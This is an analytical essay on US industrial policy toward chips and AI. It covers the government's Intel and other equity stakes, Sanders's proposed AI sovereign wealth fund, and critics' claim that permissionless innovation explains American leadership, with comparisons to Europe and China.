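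He adds that the government's other holdings have returned little, and that several were trading below the government's purchase price in early August. This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because investors in risky companies often make most of their money on one success, and many of these stakes were only months old. But the poor returns do mean that Intel's rise is not good evidence that officials choose investments well.

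Lincicome cites a calculation by Cato analysts that Intel would have been worth $268 billion less in August 2026 if its shares had grown in line with the semiconductor industry over the previous year. He believes a good part of that difference is a political premium, the extra amount investors pay for a company with government backing. He acknowledges that some of the difference reflects Tan's turnaround.

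Intel did much better than the average chip company, but the comparison does not establish why. New management, new customers and a shortage of server chips would all have raised Intel's value without any government stake. Intel also started from a very low price, and shares in troubled companies tend to rise further than average if they survive. Some of the customers may have come because of political pressure, but their orders would still bring in revenue.

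Price changes around political news are somewhat better evidence. Intel's shares rose about 20% in August 2025 after news of the stake leaked, adding less than $20 billion to its value. Lincicome says that Trump's announcement of the Apple deal added tens of billions in one day. But investors might have been reacting to the prospect of a large customer, regardless of why it came to Intel. The $268 billion gap cannot have lasted, because with the number of shares Intel had at the time of the deal, the whole company would have been worth only about $260 billion in early December.

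Lincicome also calls the premium a misallocation of capital, because money spent on Intel cannot go to better companies. This is only partly right, because when one investor buys Intel shares from another, the seller can invest the money elsewhere. Intel does receive capital when it issues new shares, as it did when the Japanese investor SoftBank put in $2 billion, and a high share price makes issuing them easier.

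### From one stake to forty

In a 2025 essay for the Cato Institute, Lincicome calls the new practice state corporatism. He distinguishes it from capitalism because the government is inside the companies instead of regulating them from outside, and from socialism because most of the ownership stays private. Washington had taken stakes in companies before, but in emergencies and with a plan to sell, while the recent stakes have no end date. After the 2008 crash, it put $50 billion into General Motors, held 60.8% of the company, and sold its shares over the next few years at a loss of $10.5 billion.

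No agency publishes a list of these deals, and the counts differ. The Cato Institute counted 31 in August. Its count was 34 at the start of October, according to Smitson (2026), in *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals*, and 40 by late October, according to Cato's Tad DeHaven, cited by Ehsan (2026) in *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*. Cato's *Government Ownership Dashboard* (2026) covers every announced deal, so some of the 40 are letters of intent that may never become contracts. The Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, counted 43 because it also includes deals by the government's development bank. Hillman (2026), in *Washington’s Growing Portfolio*, put the council's total at $27.6 billion for 37 deals in July, about a third of it for Intel.

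Public choice theory predicts that well-connected companies will get more than their share of these deals. Lincicome lists several links between officials or their families and companies in which the government has a stake. Donald Trump Jr.'s venture capital firm backs Vulcan Elements, a magnet maker, and Lutnick's former firm has connections to USA Rare Earth. These links are good reasons to investigate, but they do not establish that connections decided the awards. Lincicome also points out that L3Harris won two large missile contracts three months after the Pentagon invested $1 billion in its rocket-motor business. The Pentagon may have invested because it already planned to buy more missiles, but when a buyer owns part of the seller, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the stake influenced the purchase.

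The government has also taken a share of revenue from chip companies in which it owns no stock. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD sell certain restricted chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it allowed sales of more advanced chips for 25%. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so, as Lincicome explains, the administration collects the 25% as a tariff on chips that enter the United States before going abroad. The official reason for export controls is national security, but a payment to the Treasury does not change whether a chip is safe to sell to China. The payments also give the government a financial reason to approve sales that its security officials might oppose.

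The legal basis for the stakes is thin. The CHIPS Act, on which the Commerce Department has based more than a dozen deals, does not expressly allow the government to become a shareholder. The annual defence bill, still before Congress in November, would give the Pentagon explicit permission to take stakes, with some limits. Lincicome thinks this is the wrong approach and wants Congress to set firm terms for selling the holdings instead. In *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*, DeHaven (2026) highlights a warning that later governments could use ownership to pursue "partisan, moral, or philosophical agendas". But the government made its first forty deals without a clear law. A law with disclosure rules and sale dates would meet several of the critics' complaints, and Lincicome has called forced divestment a long shot.

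### The case for sharing the gains

Defenders of the stakes argue that grants are unfair because shareholders keep all the extra profit if the company prospers, even though the public paid for part of the factory. In 2022 Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed an amendment requiring companies that received CHIPS money to give the government shares, options on shares or a debt claim, but it failed. Three years later a Republican administration did much the same with Intel. Its economic adviser Kevin Hassett has compared the stakes to "a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund", a state-owned investment fund.

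The record of the energy loan programmes supports the defenders of the Intel stake. The government lost heavily on Solyndra, while Tesla repaid a $465 million loan from a sister programme early, in 2013. Taxpayers got interest from Tesla but no share in its later growth, whereas they do have a share in Intel. If the government could sell that share at the December price, the $17 billion gain would cover more than half of the CHIPS grants awarded by July 2026.

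Equity also seems to weaken the public choice argument, because a company has less reason to lobby for money if it has to pay for it with shares. However, the company may lobby for other kinds of help instead. Once the government owns part of a company, officials have a reason to favour it in contracts, tariffs and regulation, and those favours could be worth more than the original grant. The Apple story suggests that this danger is real.

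The government can also share in companies' gains without owning stock. It collects part of their profits through corporate tax, and many early CHIPS grants included clauses entitling it to a share of unexpectedly high earnings. These methods don't give officials a special interest in one company's share price, but they would not have raised close to $17 billion from Intel so quickly.

### Half of the AI companies

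Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 takes the idea much further. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a half stake in the largest AI companies would be worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each American a little over $1,000. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would cast the fund's votes. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them.

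Most of this money would not be a return on public investment. Sanders argues that AI companies built their products from the knowledge and creative work of millions of people, who deserve a share. Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) defends the same reasoning. This reasoning is a serious argument for some kind of payment, but it does not justify setting the share at half or paying everyone the same amount regardless of whose work the companies used.

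R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* objects that AI companies would lose revenue they need for research. This seems to misread the bill, which takes stock, not cash, and uses revenue only to decide which companies it covers. The article's better argument is that a president whose voters expect an annual payment would want AI profits to stay high, especially before an election. That would work against Sanders's other aim of letting the public slow AI down. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, told The Center Square that the government would have a conflict of interest when regulating the companies. He would tax them instead and have the government build its own AI outside the market.

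DeHaven (2026), in *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders's Sovereign Wealth Fund*, argues that Republicans who accepted the Intel stake have already conceded the principle. Mueller (2026) provides some evidence for this in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, reporting that progressives are considering how they might use the existing stakes for their own goals after the 2028 election.

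The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* states the objection most broadly: "Government participation in profits inevitably becomes government participation in direction." "Inevitably" is too strong, because Alaska has paid residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982 without running the companies the fund invests in. But Alaska spreads its money widely, while Sanders's fund would own half of a few companies that the federal government also regulates and buys from. The objection is most useful against Trump's suggestion that the public could become a partner in AI companies, which he presents as a way to share the wealth. Sanders would accept it as a description of his own bill, because he wants the public to have a say in the direction of AI.

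## Does permissionless innovation explain American leadership in AI?

Adam Thierer, one of these critics, credits American success in computing to permissionless innovation, the freedom to try new technologies without prior approval. The alternative is precautionary regulation, under which a developer must show that a product is safe before releasing it. Many laws still apply under permissionless innovation. Testifying to a House subcommittee in May 2025, Thierer listed civil rights law, product recalls and the rules against deceptive practices as remedies that already cover AI.

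The theory is that requiring approval in advance slows technology down, and that targeted support, such as grants to chosen firms, does little to speed it up. Either claim could be true without the other, and a government can subsidise and obstruct the same project. Micron, for example, has a CHIPS Act grant for its New York factory, but an environmental review helped to delay the project.

### Thierer's causal argument

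In the R Street Institute's *Winning the AI Future* (2025), based on remarks he gave that August, Thierer says that America's choice of light rules in the 1990s "made all the difference". This requires four premises:

1. The United States leads in digital technology.
2. Its policy in the 1990s was light regulation, with no government plan for the industry.
3. Places that regulated or directed their technology companies more fell behind.
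4. No other difference between the countries explains the gap.

Thierer recalls that America and Europe were roughly level when he began working on technology policy more than thirty years ago. By 2025, he says, 18 of the 25 largest digital companies were American, as were seven of the eight companies worth over $1 trillion. The United States had 75% of the world's unicorns (private start-ups worth at least $1 billion) by value, and Europe had 3%. He equates the American digital economy's output in 2022, over $4 trillion, with 10% of GDP. According to the R Street Institute's (2025) comments to the White House, the 10% refers to $2.6 trillion of value added, but the error does not affect his argument.

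The United States leads in digital companies, but not in every related technology. R Street concedes in the same comments that the country is behind in robotics.

The United States did regulate and tax the internet lightly in the 1990s. In 1996 Congress shielded websites from most liability for what their users post. The next year the Clinton administration declared that the private sector should lead in electronic commerce, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 restricted state and local taxes on internet access and online sales. But some of these measures favoured one industry. Websites gained protection from suits over readers' comments, while newspapers could still be sued over readers' letters. Thierer and Haaland put special tax relief and "regulatory dispensations" at the targeted end of their own scale.

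The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that the Clinton administration replaced direct investment with other ways of promoting American technology companies, and that "permissionless innovation" was part of the rhetoric. This stretches industrial policy to include leaving companies alone. But internet companies did get better terms than older industries, so their success is imperfect evidence of what happens when government treats all industries alike.

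### Minitel, Quaero and the European gap

Minitel, the French online service of the 1980s, is the critics' favourite European example. The state gave away terminals, and an estimated 25 million people eventually used them for banking, telephone listings and other services. Anyone who wanted to offer a service needed France Telecom's permission. Thierer and Haaland add that using Minitel cost about $23 an hour, adjusted for inflation. The open internet overtook Minitel, which closed in 2012. In *Industrial policy isn’t being done poorly; it’s just bad economics*, published in the Daily Herald, Veronique de Rugy blames Minitel's "centralized, permission-based design" for three decades of near-stagnation.

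That is good evidence for the claim about regulation, because a gatekeeper decided what people could build. It is weaker evidence against public support, which put millions of French people online years before most Americans. The internet also overtook the closed online services that American companies such as CompuServe and Prodigy ran in the 1980s without a state sponsor.

Quaero failed for different reasons. France and Germany backed it as a European rival to Google, and Thierer and Haaland put the cost at $400 million. The partners soon fell out, and the project ended in 2013 without producing a search engine. Regulators did not obstruct Quaero, so its failure is evidence only for the claim that targeted support does little. It is weaker evidence for that claim than it seems, because Microsoft spent heavily on search with its own money and did not displace Google either.

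The timing of European regulation is a problem for Thierer's account. The two laws that American critics complain about most are the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, and the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024. Google, Amazon and Facebook had won their markets well before either law. Europe had data protection rules in the 1990s, but it also gave websites some protection from liability in 2000. Heavy regulation may be one reason Europe has not caught up, but it is less convincing as the reason Europe fell behind.

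Europe has not fallen behind in every technology. Thierer and Haaland themselves note that the Dutch company ASML is the only one in the world that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips.

The fourth premise, that nothing else explains the gap, is the weakest, and the best evidence against it comes from the critics' own work. Thierer and Haaland call venture capital "clearly the driving force" behind America's digital companies. They cite a study of 1,339 American public companies founded after 1974, in which the 42% with venture backing accounted for 85% of the group's research spending. They also say that greater consumer demand was a major reason many innovations took off in America and not in Europe. The R Street Institute says that immigrant talent also helped the United States dominate the digital revolution.

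Light rules could have encouraged some of this by attracting investors and engineers. But America also had a large, rich population with one main language, which internet law did not create. The R Street comments contrast America's single digital market with a "fractured EU", which raises the possibility that companies gain more from having a single set of rules than from having few rules.

These causes are hard to separate because there are so few countries to compare. Critics of industrial policy make this point when its supporters claim a success. In their Cato Institute paper, Lincicome and Zhu quote the economists Howard Pack and Kamal Saggi, who say that nobody can credit industrial policy for Japan's rise without knowing how Japan would have done under free markets. By the same standard, nobody can say that light regulation "made all the difference" to America without knowing how it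 would have done under heavier regulation.

Comparing industries within one country would be a better test, because the language, investors and universities would stay much the same. Thierer mentions commercial drones, an industry where he thinks overregulation has held America back for a decade. He offers no figures, and China's manufacturing strength would also explain much of America's lag.

### Who built the internet?

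ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew, began in 1969 as a project of the Pentagon research agency now called DARPA. It linked computers at universities and research centres. In the 1970s DARPA paid for work on a common set of rules that would let separate networks exchange data, and ARPANET adopted them in 1983. The National Science Foundation then built a larger network for universities, and ARPANET closed in 1990. The foundation at first restricted commercial traffic on its network but relaxed the rules in the early 1990s, and private networks took over in 1995.

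Thierer and Haaland argue that the modern internet became possible only when the Clinton administration opened ARPANET to business. ARPANET no longer existed by then, but the argument applies equally well to its successor. They rely on the historian Shane Greenstein, who found that no single organisation orchestrated the internet's design, building and operation. Many companies then tried different uses for the open network, including online shops and social media, which no official had planned.

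The economist Mariana Mazzucato draws the opposite lesson in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013). She argues that government was the main force behind the internet and the technologies in the iPhone, and that it should now choose a direction for technological change and invest in it. Thierer and Haaland reply that she mistakes unintended consequences for intended ones. They also ask why Europe's more ambitious industrial policies did not produce greater benefits and point out that the Industrial Revolution happened with almost no targeted support.

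Both sides are partly right because they describe different decades. The state paid for the network for about 25 years before private companies turned it into a mass market. The critics' account explains the second period well but explains little about the first. DARPA planned a network, paid contractors to build it and funded the protocols that still carry internet traffic, though it did not plan a commercial internet. This work was more directed than the open-ended basic research that the critics accept. They can exclude it under the narrow definition of industrial policy, but then they cannot also use the internet as evidence that government direction doesn't help.

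Even the handover involved planning, with the National Science Foundation arranging for exchange points where commercial networks could pass traffic to one another. Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular, came from a federally funded computing centre at the University of Illinois. Thierer and Haaland quote one of its developers, Marc Andreessen, now a venture capitalist, on the failure of industrial policy for televisions.

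The web is better evidence for Thierer. Tim Berners-Lee invented it at CERN, a publicly funded European physics laboratory, but American rather than European companies built most of the large businesses on it.

In *AI and Tech Industrial Policy*, a history for the AI Now Institute, Glickman makes the case for the state's role in AI. DARPA opened an office for computing research in 1962, and its funding turned AI from a few small projects into a large field. Until recently, Glickman writes, the federal government provided most of the funding for American research in AI and related subjects. When companies abandoned areas such as speech recognition and image processing because products seemed too far off, public money kept the work going.

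Her history also shows that governments lose patience. In 1969 Congress barred the military from funding research that had no military application. By 1975 Pentagon funding for mathematics and computer science had fallen to its lowest level in two decades.

Federal money also explains less about the latest AI systems than about earlier ones. The latest systems use neural networks, which learn from examples. Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto did some of the most important work on these networks with Canadian public funding, and Google researchers designed the transformer, the basis of today's language models, in 2017. Canada's spending helped create an industry whose biggest companies are American. So public research seems to have been essential to AI, but it does not by itself explain why the United States leads.

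Thierer and Haaland cite a 2003 study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The study found no clear link between public research and economic growth, at least in the short term. But a short-term study would have missed the economic benefits of the internet, which took a quarter of a century to appear.

### China and DeepSeek

China is the hardest case for Thierer, because its government both controls and subsidises technology companies. In 2021 he and Haaland attributed China's lag in AI to excessive state control, which they thought had probably thwarted innovation. They described the government's campaign against Alibaba, whose founder had criticised financial regulators. They also thought China could not run the complex neural networks needed for breakthroughs, because it could not make advanced chips.

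In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a downloadable model that competed with the best American ones and reportedly cost much less. Alibaba and Tencent soon released strong models too. That April Thierer (2025) testified to Congress under the heading "China Has Caught Up" and admitted he was stunned by how quickly it had. Ten months earlier he had told another committee that America was lucky not to face such a rival yet.

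Thierer reconciles this with his thesis by saying that China used industrial policy and stole intellectual property, while America's advantage is freedom. "We won't beat China by copying China", he told the committee. He also credits Chinese developers with a talent for building cheap systems quickly. But if industrial policy helped China catch up, then targeted support can work, at least for a country that is behind. If it didn't help, Chinese companies caught up despite state control that was supposed to hold them back. Thierer has used the same theory to explain why China was behind and to advise America after China caught up, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

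His best defence is that it is easier to catch up than to lead. Branstetter and Li argue in *The Challenges of Chinese Industrial Policy* that China's planners once wanted to reproduce abilities that existed elsewhere, but now want to create entirely new ones. Creating new ones is difficult even for the best venture capitalists, and probably at least as difficult for officials.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. America still leads overall, but China leads in open models, where Thierer testified that American supremacy is "crucial". The three-month gap does not show whether China could take the overall lead, since a country that is good only at following might stay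 three months behind for years.

China's progress rules out the strongest version of the claim about regulation. Since 2023 Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many AI services to the public, and their chatbots must obey censorship rules. These requirements are the opposite of permissionless innovation, yet they haven't kept Chinese companies from being among the leaders in AI. The rules may still have slowed them down. They apply to public services, not research, so developers can train and test new models without approval.

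The claim about targeted support is harder to judge. The China scholar Barry Naughton, whom Thierer and Haaland quote, found that industrial policy played no role in the growth that made China the world's second-largest economy, because it "essentially did not exist before 2006". He credits market reforms and deeper structural causes. But Branstetter and Li point out that China issued its first industrial policy document in 1989, after officials visited Japan to study its methods. The document sorted industries into those to support, restrict or prohibit. They still agree with Naughton that market reforms mattered more in the 1990s, and that the turning point came in 2006, with a plan for Chinese companies to develop their own frontier technology.

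Naughton's finding is a good argument against crediting planners with China's economic rise, but it has little bearing on AI, because China's AI industry developed after 2006, when industrial policy was at its most ambitious. Thierer and Haaland cite a Harvard study that put government subsidies at more than 22% of private research spending in China. Branstetter and Li mention research suggesting that government purchases and data may have helped Chinese companies develop facial recognition.

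But the timing doesn't prove that the support worked. A Chinese hedge fund, not a state programme, funded DeepSeek. The government also spread its support over so many industries that Branstetter and Li hesitate to call it narrowly targeted. In chips, where the state spent heavily, Thierer and Haaland pointed in 2021 to six multibillion-dollar projects that had failed within two years.

American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, so part of the remaining American lead may be due to government restrictions. Thierer now doubts that such controls can hold China back for long.

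### What the critics would do instead

The critics want the government to improve conditions for everyone who builds technology. Immigration is perhaps the policy with the strongest case, since it adds skilled people without requiring officials to choose which companies to support. The R Street Institute says America has benefited from a "brain drain" of Chinese AI talent, but warns that China now trains and keeps more of its engineers.

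R Street also wants faster permits for power plants and transmission lines. A new power plant typically waits five years for an agreement to connect to the grid, which is a long time for an AI company planning a data centre. R Street would let data centres choose their electricity supplier and build next to power plants, and whoever makes new grid equipment necessary would generally pay for it. These reforms are useful whatever one thinks of subsidies.

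Thierer and Haaland would keep public money for research but spend it mainly on general work at universities and government laboratories. They see waste even there. In a survey of more than 13,000 leaders of federally funded projects, respondents said that meeting official requirements took up 42% of their research time. This is one reason Thierer and Haaland like prizes, which pay for a result and need less supervision. Their oldest example is the £20,000 that the British government offered in the early 1700s for a way to find longitude at sea, which helped to produce the marine chronometer. Prizes work best when officials can describe the result they want in advance, which nobody could have done for the internet.

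The critics prefer existing law to new rules written for AI. In 2025, Thierer asked Congress for a "learning period moratorium", a pause on state and local AI rules, because more than 1,000 AI bills had appeared across the country in under five months. Under his proposal, states could still pass laws that applied to all technologies. The Senate dropped a similar moratorium from that summer's budget bill.

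President Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan divided the critics. Thierer welcomed it as a "try-first" plan that generally embraced permissionless innovation. *Here's How the AI Action Plan Will Accelerate—and Throttle—AI Innovation*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, praised only about half of it.

| Part of the plan | Reason's verdict | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold federal AI funds from states with burdensome AI rules | Welcomes | Targeted at AI |
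| Ask the public which federal rules hold AI back | Welcomes | Targeted at AI |
| Write a national plan for federal AI research | Rejects | General for basic research, targeted for applied work |
| Use the CHIPS Act to develop manufacturing technology | Rejects | Targeted |
| Give AI skills priority in education and training funds | Rejects | Targeted |

Reason judges the plan by whether the government spends money or gets out of the way. Thierer and Haaland's test is different: it accepts basic research and treats a favour to one industry as suspect even if it costs nothing. Reason argues that AI needs no taxpayer money because private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024, almost twelve times the Chinese figure of $9.3 billion. But those figures leave out Chinese state spending. They also don't show who paid for AI during the decades before products were close to market, when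 companies saw no profit in it.

In 2026 the critics have written more about regulation than about research. In March the White House published a framework for a national AI law. Reason's *Trump just released a framework to govern AI* (2026) explains that the framework would override state rules on AI development and stop states from punishing developers for other people's crimes, but would let states keep their zoning laws and police powers. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* calls it a sensible basis for governing AI. Thierer contrasted it with Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn's "regulate-first" bill, which includes rules on children's online safety.

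In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) says the bill contains some of the most radical interventions ever proposed in American legislation. This kind of proposal is the hardest to answer with Thierer's principle. Dealing with harms as they appear makes sense when someone can repair the damage, but many supporters of a ban fear a disaster that nobody could undo.

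The midterm elections have since made new federal rules more likely. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) writes for the Cato Institute that many members want heavy-handed regulation but would have to get it past a presidential veto, and sees an opening for a light federal law. Such a law could give American companies the uniform market that Europe lacks. But if it also overrode state rules, it would stop states from learning which approaches work through the kind of trial and error that the critics admire in markets.
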